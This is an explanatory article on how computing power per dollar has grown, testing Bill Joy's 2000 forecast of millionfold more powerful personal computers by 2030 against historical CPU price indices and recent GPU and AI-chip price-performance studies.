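# Growth in Computing Power per Dollar and the Projection of a Millionfold Rise in Personal Computing

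## The millionfold projection and how computing power per dollar is measured

Computing power per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys. It has risen steeply since electronic computers first went on sale, and forecasters have often extrapolated the trend to predict what later machines will do. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made one such extrapolation in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He feared that individuals would combine that power with new tools in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, and gain a capacity for mass killing that only states had held.

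Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix, which became a standard operating system in universities, and since 1997 he had co-chaired the committee that advised the US president on information technology.

### What Joy projected, and for when

*Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000) quotes the central passage, in which Joy wrote that engineers could match or exceed the pace of Moore's law for three more decades. He expected that by 2030 they would probably know how to make, "in quantity", computers "a million times as powerful" as a PC of 2000. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. People often also use the name for growth in computer speed, or in the speed that a dollar buys.

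The words "in quantity" rule out a single giant machine in a government laboratory. Joy gave no price, though the comparison with personal computers suggests machines that ordinary people could afford. He had made the same projection six months earlier, in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The date in that talk was 2029, but both versions allow thirty years.

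The two-decade versions of the projection come from sources other than Joy's essay. In Salon's interview *Killjoy* (2000), Joy spoke of everybody having such computers "within 20 or 30 years, probably sooner". McManus's *Microsoft's Myrhvold Gazes Into Computing's Future* reports a 1997 lecture at the US National Institutes of Health in which Nathan Myhrvold, then chief technology officer of Microsoft, predicted a millionfold rise in twenty years. Myhrvold talked about children making feature films at home and drew no link to mass destruction. Joy's essay does contain a figure of twenty years, which may have added to the confusion, but it refers to "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule.

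### Why he moved the end of Moore's law

Joy had once thought that Moore's law might run out by about 2010, but he explained his change of mind to software developers at Sun's JavaOne conference in 2000, IT World Canada reported. He had worried that the cost of a chip factory was climbing almost as fast as the density of the chips. He had also worried about a physical limit, because transistors need thin insulating layers and a layer can't be thinner than one atom.

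Experiments on single molecules changed Joy's forecast. Physicists and chemists had learned to hold a molecule between two microscope probes, apply a voltage and measure its electrical response. Some families of molecules behaved like switches. Others could store information because they twisted under the voltage and stayed twisted, far longer than an ordinary memory cell kept its charge. Joy reasoned that engineers could use both kinds to go on shrinking circuits after silicon had reached its limit. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that molecular electronics would work much like existing electronics at a scale about three thousand times smaller.

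Laboratory results were thin support for this projection. Making a chip from molecules that switch would still require fixing billions of them to a surface and wiring them into circuits. MIT Technology Review's *Nano Hype* gave 2014 as a widely accepted estimate of when silicon would reach its limits, and mocked the molecular computer as cavalry riding in at the last moment. Yet Joy expected the industry to switch to molecular electronics within the decade, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*. Even if his reason for expecting thirty years of growth proved wrong, the projection could still come true by some other route.

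### From computing power to "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"

In his Academy talk, Joy said that the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century had often required large operations, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people could reach. He expected the technologies of the next century to be small, portable and usable by small groups. In the *Wired* essay he went further: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He therefore used the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

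In Joy's argument, computing matters at the design stage. He told Walker that biologists still had to run laboratory experiments but dreamed of doing genetic engineering by computation, and that as a field becomes more computational, the barrier to entry falls and eventually disappears. At Harvard in May 2000, he said someone might scan the human immune system for holes and make "the perfect pathogen", as Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. Described this way, designing a disease is a search through possibilities, and a faster computer can check more of them.

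Making a thousand bombs takes a factory, but the maker of a contagious organism needs only one working copy because the organism spreads by replicating itself. At Harvard, Joy compared this to the "I Love You" computer virus, which had just spread around the world.

Joy moved quickly from designing a disease to producing one, which is a large step. He told Salon that people with computers a million times as powerful would "have the ability to manufacture whatever they can design". Producing a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and Joy was counting on progress in genetics and nanotechnology to make those cheap as well. In a symposium remark that appears in Stanford University's *General Trends*, he likewise combined computing power with the ability to manipulate physical and biological matter. The millionfold increase is therefore only half of his premise, and it could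 happen without the danger he attached to it. The danger might also arise from a smaller increase, since Joy guessed in the Salon interview that a would-be designer might need a PC only 10,000 or 100,000 times faster than those of 2000.

### The arithmetic of a millionfold

A millionfold rise is very nearly twenty doublings, which multiply a quantity by 1,048,576. When a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, its doubling time is the number of years each doubling takes. If the doubling time is *d* years, the quantity is multiplied by 2 raised to the power *T*/*d* over *T* years. A millionfold rise over thirty years requires a doubling every eighteen months, or growth of about 58% a year. Over twenty years, it requires a doubling every year, or annual growth of almost 100%.

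| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in 20 years | Gain in 30 years | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000,000 | 20 |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 10,300 | 1,050,000 | 30 |
| 2 years | 41% | 1,020 | 32,800 | 40 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 256 | 4,100 | 50 |

Joy's number is therefore the result of applying the eighteen-month version of Moore's law, which Castillo heard him use at Harvard, over thirty years. The two-year doubling that describes transistor counts gives a gain of about 33,000 over the same period. The six-month difference in doubling time changes the result by a factor of 32, and many people in 2000 quoted either doubling time as "Moore's law" without noting the difference.

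The two rates are easily confused, as Myhrvold's lecture shows. A millionfold increase in twenty years requires a doubling every year. But McManus recorded that Myhrvold also predicted computers would match the human brain in twenty to thirty years and have twice its power eighteen months later. Doubling every eighteen months gives an increase of about 10,000-fold in twenty years, a hundredth of what he had predicted.

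Joy's later forecast was more modest. In a 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy expected the smallest features on chips to shrink from 65 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to about 10, and chips to improve roughly a hundredfold by 2020, which means doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, chips would improve about 19,000-fold in thirty years.

### What "powerful" can mean

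Joy described the improvement in terms of power, speed and price, which are different quantities and need not improve at the same rate. In *Wired* he wrote "powerful", and at Harvard he said "fast". In 2006 he predicted that a computer that then cost $1,000 would cost $10 in 2020.

Engineers usually measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, such as 3.7 times 0.052. TOP500, the organisation that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers (a bit is a single 0 or 1).

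The 64-bit number format, FP64, carries about sixteen decimal digits, while the 32-bit format (FP32) carries about seven and the 16-bit format (FP16) about three. An FP4 number has four bits and can take at most sixteen different values. More bits bring more precision, but each number then needs more storage and more work to process, according to *Machine Learning Hardware* by the research group Epoch AI. AI developers have been moving to shorter formats, though a weather model may need the long ones.

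Adding up FLOP/s without checking the number format can produce large errors. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* discussed a Chinese plan to add about 100 exaFLOPS of computing by 2025 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). El Capitan, an American supercomputer, cost about $600 million for two exaFLOPS. At that price the Chinese plan would cost about $30 billion, which HPCwire found senseless. The planners were probably counting operations on shorter numbers.

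A chip's peak performance is a theoretical figure, calculated by multiplying the operations it can complete in each tick of its clock by the number of ticks per second. TOP500 gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2 processor, which ran at 1.5 billion ticks per second and completed four operations in each, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. No program will exceed that rate, and most fall well short. The algorithm, the size of the problem, the software and the design of the machine all affect the result, and a processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data from memory.

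Clock speed alone is a poor substitute for these measures because it leaves out how much work a processor does in each tick, though writers in 2000 relied on it. Dixon listed the clock speeds of personal computers from 4.77 million ticks per second in 1981 to a billion in 2000, and judged that they were on target to double every two years. By his figures, the rise was about 210-fold, or a doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every two years would have given a rise of more than 700-fold.

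Much of the later growth in computing came from doing more calculations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, carries out many calculations in parallel. Parallel hardware helps when a job splits into independent pieces, such as searching through millions of candidate keys or molecules. If each step needs the result of the step before, a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. So a machine can perform a million times as many operations in total but run some programs only a little faster.

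Different measures of computing power have grown at different rates in the chips that the American company NVIDIA sells for data centres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, tracks these chips from the mid-2000s through 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, every 1.67 years for 32-bit, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years for 64-bit, depending on the group of chips. Memory size and the rate at which data moves to and from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If these rates held for thirty years, 16-bit speed would rise about two millionfold, enough to meet Joy's projection, but 32-bit speed would rise only about 250,000-fold and memory about 500-fold.

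Comparing speeds measured at different numerical precisions is even more misleading. NVIDIA's admirers base "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, on peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in older chips and 4-bit arithmetic in newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this change in precision nearly doubles the estimate of progress. Part of the gain is real, since AI programs do use shorter numbers, but users who need 64-bit precision get none of it.

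Specialised circuits raise a similar difficulty. Since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre chips have contained tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers at once, the main operation in modern AI. Epoch AI separates the growth in raw operations per second, about 20% a year, from the further gains due to tensor cores and shorter number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for counting tensor cores together with the rest of the chip. That is right for someone training an AI model, but the 20% figure is more accurate for someone whose program does no such multiplication. Growth of 20% a year for thirty years is about a 240-fold increase.

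### The price of a machine and the cost of using it

Price-performance divides one of these measures by a sum of money, and both need careful definition. A common definition, used by Our World in Data, is a GPU's peak 32-bit speed per dollar of its purchase price, adjusted for inflation. A card with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s and a price of $500 would score 20 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Dividing by price matters because faster chips may also cost more. In the data Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled, the release prices of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed.

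The purchase price of a chip is also only part of the cost of computing, because the owner must pay for electricity, cooling, a building and the other parts of the computer. The NVIDIA chips improved faster per watt than per dollar, so at a constant electricity price, the power cost of each operation fell faster than the hardware cost. Release prices can understate what buyers pay, since a chip in short supply can sell for much more than its maker first asked.

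A customer who rents from a cloud company (a firm that hires out computers over the internet) pays by the hour, and the fee covers the owner's costs, the hours when the machine is idle and whatever profit the market allows. Rents can therefore rise while chips improve, or fall while the price of a new chip stays the same. If a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent, a thousand of them cost $30 million to buy but $48,000 to rent for a day. Joy pictured a dangerous individual with a powerful computer at home, but someone who needs only one very large calculation has no reason to own the machine, so what they can afford depends on the rent.

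## Historical price records of computers and processors

Joy's projected millionfold rise requires computing power per dollar to double every eighteen months for thirty years. Two kinds of price record are long enough to compare with that pace. In one, researchers choose a standard calculation and work out what it cost to do by hand and then on successive machines. In the other, economists follow the prices of particular products and adjust them for improvements in quality, as official statisticians do when they measure inflation. Both show that computing got cheaper very fast until the early 2000s, but researchers disagree about the years since.

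### The cost of a standard calculation since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest record, with figures on 253 devices. They range from mechanical adding machines through the relay and vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s to computers built around microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip. Nordhaus measured computing power relative to hand calculation, so a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in eighty has about one unit. On that scale, the VAX 11/780, a computer of the late 1970s, rates about 150 million.

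No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus changed the test as the machines changed and linked the results. For the oldest devices he used the time an addition takes, and counted multiplication as repeated addition. For electronic computers he could draw on formulas such as one by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

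The first bracket rises with a machine's memory and its word length, the number of bits it handles at once. The second bracket is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a clerk, this is about 16 seconds. For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which measure how fast a computer runs a set of programs. The SPEC2000 benchmark, from the industry body Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, includes a chess program, file compression and a simulation of airflow.

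He calculated the cost of computing by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. A million standard computations took 278 hours by hand and cost about $458 in 2006 dollars. Machines from 1900 to 1939 were typically 18 times as fast as a clerk but reduced the cost only to $92. The cost fell to 3.4 cents by the 1960s and to about one seven-billionth of a dollar by 2000–2006. From 1850 to 2006, the price of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion relative to other prices and 73 trillion relative to wages.

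Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Nordhaus's statistical test dated the break in the trend to 1944, though it could not distinguish that year from the years around it. He reports logarithmic growth rates, which the table converts to ordinary percentages and doubling times. The last column shows how much growth each decade's rate would produce over thirty years.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Gain over 30 years at that pace |
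|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | 1.2 |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years | 750,000 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years | 340,000 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years | 54,000 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years | 650 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years | 4.8 billion |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years | 83 million |

Nordhaus's average rate since 1945 is a doubling every 1.5 years, or a 730,000-fold gain in thirty years, which is almost exactly Joy's rate. The pace since 1980 had been faster still, and would have produced a millionfold gain in less than 22 years. So when Joy wrote, the historical record supported his projection, and even the twenty-year version looked reasonable based on recent experience. But a forecaster in 1985 who relied on recent experience would have predicted a 650-fold gain. Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch in the 1960s and 1970s.

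An index that chains together different tests over a factor of trillions could easily accumulate errors. Nordhaus checked it by having a colleague time a 1.7-gigahertz Dell PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula then rated the Dell at 470 billion times hand calculation, close to the chained index's 410 billion. But by those timings, the Dell's arithmetic alone was about 46 billion times as fast as a clerk's. The formula also counts memory and longer words, which raises the rating roughly tenfold, and another formula might have given them less weight.

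The choice of benchmark affects measured growth over short periods too. Nordhaus compared the scores of 30 PCs from a single year, 1999 or just before, on two popular office benchmarks. Performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on one and 46% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference to him. From 1992 to 2002, a PC benchmark showed growth of 68% a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years, while his own measure showed 86%, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

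Data from before 1945 are rough, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person working by hand, but someone with the lowest grade of abacus licence was only about 10% faster than by hand. Errors of that size hardly matter against a factor of seven trillion, and they don't affect the postwar rates.

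Nordhaus's record has two further lessons for Joy's argument. First, small machines provided the cheapest computing. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell PC. Two years of falling prices account for perhaps a factor of three, and the rest is a real advantage for machines an individual could own. Second, a fall in price does not bring an equal gain in usefulness. Nordhaus thought that people put computing to less valuable uses as it got cheaper, so the worth of an extra calculation probably fell about as fast as its price.

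### Whether growth was faster than exponential

Growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential. Some forecasters think computing has grown faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If they are right, a projection like Joy's is too low.

The data for testing this come from Koh and Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They classified technologies by function (storage, transport or transformation) rather than by design, so mechanical calculators and supercomputers belong to one series. They measured computing in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and MIPS per dollar. Magee explained in a 2007 presentation that such measures cover both small and large improvements in technical capability, but not how widely a technology has spread.

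Koh and Magee had fitted a constant growth rate to their series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on six of them, two each for storage, transmission and computing. They kept only the record-breakers, machines better than anything earlier in the data, and fitted a curve flexible enough to grow faster or slower than an exponential:

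y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance in year t, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls each year by a constant amount, about 0.69 years times the absolute value of λ. With λ at −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years, at which point the formula gives infinite performance.

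Nagy and colleagues found a statistically significant negative λ in all six series, so they rejected constant exponential growth. They thought the hyperbolic curve must fail before performance becomes infinite, but the data were too uncertain to predict when.

They also fitted two other curves: a slower exponential followed by a faster one, with the break point fitted to the data, and a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The two-piece curve scored best on five of the six series after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the margins were too small to show which curve is right. The curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely when extended a few decades.

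The two-piece result weakens the case for continuing acceleration. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century, and any smooth curve fitted to a long slow period followed by a fast one will bend upwards. In Nordhaus's record, most of the bend comes from the single change in the 1940s. After that, his rates fall for three decades, jump, and ease off again. Nagy and colleagues themselves warned that a curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly.

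The series they used stopped shortly after 2000. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of AI, extended it in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), using figures from hardware-review websites. Inflation-adjusted MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. But an instruction count can combine the work of all the processors on a modern chip, which can hide a slowdown in each one.

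### The end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, making a transistor smaller also let it run faster for no extra power, a relationship called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), times the square of the voltage, times the clock speed. Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width halves its area, reduces its capacitance and voltage to 0.7 of their old values, and lets the clock run 1.4 times as fast. The smaller transistor therefore draws 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half the old power. Twice as many fit on the chip, so the whole chip runs 40% faster on the same power as before.

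The scheme depends on lowering the voltage. In the mid-2000s engineers could not lower it much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage in the example above stays the same, each smaller transistor draws as much power as the old one and the full chip draws twice as much, which soon makes it too hot. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady and using the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors on the same chip.

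In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's record from 2007 to 2022. They used SPEC scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in PCs and servers. To link an old version of the benchmark to a new one, they used a machine that had been tested on both. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 version and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so one point on the newer scale equals about 8.4 on the older. They then matched the scores to chip prices from three hardware websites.

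SPEC publishes "speed" scores, which measure how fast a computer finishes one task, and "rate" scores, which measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores can raise the rate score without raising the speed score. The table gives the yearly change in the price of computing on each kind of score, for whole-number and floating-point work. Coyle and Hampton report their results as base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than the ordinary percentages used here.

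| Period | Speed, whole numbers | Speed, floating point | Rate, whole numbers | Rate, floating point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | −22% | −30% | −44% | −45% | −36% |
| 2005–2015 | −13% | −17% | −22% | −21% | −19% |
| 2015–2022 | −5% | +15% | −11% | −9% | −3% |

The average doubling time of computing per dollar rose from 1.5 years before 2005 to 3.4 years in the following decade and about 21 years after 2015. For a single floating-point task, computing became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and similar work had raised demand for chips good at floating-point arithmetic, and that pandemic shortages pushed prices up further.

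From 2000 to 2022, the price of CPU computing fell roughly a hundredfold. It fell several hundredfold for work that can be split across cores, and 15- to 20-fold for work that can't. At the pace Joy projected, it would have fallen 25,000-fold.

When the slowdown began is less clear than the abstracts suggest. The working paper dates it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates it to 2010. But Coyle and Hampton's regressions show the price falling only about half as fast after 2005 as before, and the change is statistically significant on three of the four scores. They chose the break points, 2005 and 2015, in advance, the first because Dennard scaling had just ended. Their method can therefore show that the price fell more slowly in one period than another, but not the year in which the pace changed.

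### Matched models and hedonic prices

The number of computers is a poor measure of the amount of computing, because a cheap desktop now outperforms anything on sale fifty years earlier, as the National Academies' *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005) pointed out. Improving quality also makes prices hard for statisticians to compare. If this year's $200 processor is much better than last year's, the price of computing has fallen even though the label price has not. A quality-adjusted price index tries to measure that fall, but two ways of building one can give different answers, as a small invented example shows.

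| Chip | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old basic | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| Old fast | 400 | $200 | $200 |
| New basic | 400 | not on sale | $100 |
| New fast | 1,600 | not on sale | $200 |

The matched-model method compares each product's price only with that same product's earlier price. The new chips have no price in year 1, so the statistician compares only the old ones, whose prices haven't changed, and records no decline. The method works well if the maker cuts the old chips to $50 and $100 when better ones arrive, because the index then falls by half. It fails when the maker keeps selling the old chips at their old prices while buyers switch to the new ones.

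The hedonic method estimates what buyers pay for a product's characteristics. In year 1, quadrupling the speed doubled the price, and the same was true of the new chips in year 2, but at lower prices. A speed of 400 cost $200 in year 1 and $100 among the new chips, so the hedonic index falls by 50%. But a simple regression of price on speed that also includes the old chips' unchanged prices gives a fall of only about 19%.

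Hedonic price estimates also depend on which characteristics the model includes. Nordhaus noted that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' hedonic formula for desktop computers, which it dropped after 2003, measured processor performance only by clock speed. Once clock speeds stalled, that formula would have missed all the extra work a four-core processor could do. Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that a small set of chip characteristics explains 99% of the differences between processors on common benchmarks, and argued that any hedonic model should include them.

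### The dispute over Intel's prices

In the US producer price index, the official measure of what manufacturers charge, semiconductor prices fell quickly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and then almost stopped falling. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) suspected that the slowdown came from the way the index measured prices. According to the column *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, Oliner said the slowdown made no sense in an industry that still seemed innovative.

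The three economists found that Intel, which dominated the market for microprocessors, had in earlier years cut a chip's posted price as the chip aged. Over the 2000s its posted prices became much stickier, as in the example above, and the matched-model index stopped capturing the improvement.

The hedonic index of processor prices built by Byrne and colleagues tracked the official index until 2004 and then fell faster. From 2008 to 2013 it fell by 43% a year, compared with 8% for the official index, according to the working-paper version of their study. At those rates, a dollar would buy about 17 times as much processor performance after five years by their index, and 1.5 times as much by the official one.

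Flamm disagreed. He built his own hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors, using retail sale prices as well as Intel's list prices, and found a marked slowdown over the same decade. Other public price data also showed a slowdown. He estimated that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year while Moore's law lasted, halving every two to three years. Nordhaus's price of computing fell by about half every year at its fastest, so much of that decline must have had other causes, and faster clock speeds are an obvious candidate. Without gains in clock speed, the price of computing should fall at a rate closer to that of transistor costs. Coyle and Hampton found a decline of 19% a year for 2005 to 2015, which is close to Flamm's range for transistors.

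Their data also make the 43% hard to accept as a general rate. In every period, processor performance took more than two years to double, so it rose less than sixfold in five years. For a 17-fold gain per dollar, the price of a chip at the same place in the range would also have had to fall by about two-thirds. SPEC results come disproportionately from servers, and desktop chips may have done better. Even so, processors most likely kept getting cheaper much faster than the official index showed, though much more slowly than in the 1990s. After 2015 the gap with the official index closed, and both that index and Coyle and Hampton's average fell by about 3% a year.

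Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reported that Byrne and colleagues wondered why computers were not getting much cheaper when processors were. They suspected that the official price index for computers was faulty too. Part of the explanation may be that the processor is only a fraction of a computer's price. Nordhaus found that in late 2005 an Intel processor priced at $218 went into a Dell PC that cost $809. If the processor is 27% of the price, a 43% fall in its quality-adjusted cost lowers the computer's price by only about 12%. The rest of the price covers the case, drives, software and assembly, so a chip index alone exaggerates how quickly a home computer gets cheaper.

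### Whose prices, and which machines

Large customers may negotiate discounts that never appear in public price lists. Coyle and Hampton took their prices partly from Amazon and eBay and partly from websites where volunteers had entered them. In slides from 2017, Flamm described US public data on chip prices as non-existent and private data as getting worse, probably because the industry had consolidated into fewer firms.

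Prices also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. A chipmaker facing a strong competitor accepts a smaller profit margin, and prices fall faster than costs. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel therefore cautioned researchers against treating movements in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, even over fairly long periods. This is less of a problem when the question is what individuals can afford, because a shortage that doubles the price of a processor puts it out of reach just as slow engineering would.

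The largest uncertainty in the recent record is which machines to count. Nordhaus followed general-purpose computers, and Coyle and Hampton began with CPUs, but a growing share of computing had moved to graphics processors, whose price per unit of 32-bit performance was still falling by about 17% a year between 2015 and 2022. No one knew how much computing ran on each, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. They found that the overall price of computing fell by about 4% a year after 2015 if graphics processors had reached 5% of the total by 2022, and by 17% a year if they had reached half.

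## Data sets of graphics processors and AI chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) kept getting cheaper per unit of speed after ordinary processors had almost stopped, so the recent case for a projection like Joy's depends on them. Researchers fit growth rates to the published speeds and prices of many models. Most estimates since 2022 show computing per dollar growing by 30% to 49% a year, below the 58% needed for Joy's millionfold rise in thirty years.

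### The estimates side by side

The early GPU studies disagreed too widely to be much use to a forecaster. In 2018 the Median Group put the doubling time of 32-bit speed per dollar at 1.5 years, and in 2019 Bergal put it at 4.4 years. Over twenty years, the first rate gives a 10,000-fold gain and the second about 23-fold. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed both studies in 2022 and found problems in the Median Group's estimates that the group later corrected. They also assembled a larger data set of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. They left out older cards because makers had published no peak speed for most of them.

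Across the whole set, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of 33% a year. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the confidence interval is 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference may be due to chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that AI laboratories had bought better cards as their budgets grew, which would explain part of the faster trend.

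Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which make up more than 90% of the data-centre GPU market. They found release prices for 68 of the 102 models that came out between 2007 and 2025. Speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% a year for 32-bit. In models with few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, 64-bit speed per dollar rose by only 4.9% a year.

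*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports this rate of improvement for leading data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, the price used for each chip is one-eighth of the price of a complete server with eight GPUs. This includes the surrounding electronics, which a buyer also needs.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when it will be cheaper to generate an AI image afresh than to store it. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, they found that the price of 16-bit speed fell by 30% a year, so a dollar bought 43% more each year (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). This is faster than Rahman's trend, in which a dollar bought 30% more each year. When Zheng and colleagues rated each chip by its speed in the shortest number format it supports, the price fell by 41% a year, and a dollar bought 69% more.

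In 2026 Epoch AI weighted chips by how much buyers spent on them. It found growth of 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

| Source | Chips | Measure of speed | Price | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI | 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Single card | 33% |
| The same | 26 GPUs used for AI | 32-bit | Single card | 40% |
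| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak speed | Share of a server, inflation-adjusted | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Release price, unadjusted | 40.8% |
| The same | The same | 32-bit | Release price, unadjusted | 31.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | Single chip | 43% |
| The same | The same | Shortest format | Single chip | 69% |
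| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Operations × bits | Purchase price or procurement cost, inflation-adjusted | 49% |

Some of the spread comes from how the estimates treat inflation. In unadjusted dollars, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%, which is much closer to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 40.8%. US consumer prices rose by roughly 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so Del Sozzo and colleagues' two rates would be about 44% and 35% in constant dollars.

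The studies also share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Zheng and colleagues fitted their curves to Epoch AI's hardware database, and Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* is a version of the same database. It covers only chips designed for machine learning or used to train AI models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

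### Which chips, and at what price

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticised Epoch AI's earlier trends for giving rarely used devices the same weight as the chips that do most of the world's AI work. The criticism is fair for measuring how fast AI companies' hardware improves, but Joy was thinking of individuals, who are more likely to own a gaming card.

In a 2023 analysis, Epoch AI found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card for home computers, gave the most 32-bit arithmetic per dollar of any chip in its AI data set. By Epoch AI's figures, it gave roughly thirty times as much as NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that then cost about $30,000. At 16 bits, where the H100 can use its tensor cores, the gaming card still gave about four times as much per dollar. Its advantage shrinks on jobs that must run across many chips, because H100s exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, seven times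 the rate of the ordinary connection inside a PC.

The best single chip, meanwhile, has come to cost more than most people can afford. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' set of each year's fastest NVIDIA chips, release prices ranged from $1,300 to $55,000 and rose by 22.7% a year. Speed per dollar rose two to three percentage points more slowly in this set than across the whole range. A person with $1,000 can't buy the newest chip but can rent it by the hour.

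Epoch AI's spending-weighted series answers a different question, namely what the average dollar bought in each quarter:

performance per dollar = (sum of each chip's performance × units sold) ÷ (sum of each chip's price × units sold)

A chip that accounts for half of all spending therefore has half the weight in the average. The table shows three of the twelve quarters. The chips include NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300, as well as Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, which Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres.

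| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Spending, early 2023 ($bn) | Spending, spring 2024 ($bn) | Spending, late 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.63 | 0.8 | – | – |
| H100 and H200 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.31 | – | 2.8 | – |
| GB200 | 1.76 | – | – | 15.5 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | – | – | 32.0 |
| Trainium2 | 4.2 to 4.4 | – | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | – | – | 1.6 |
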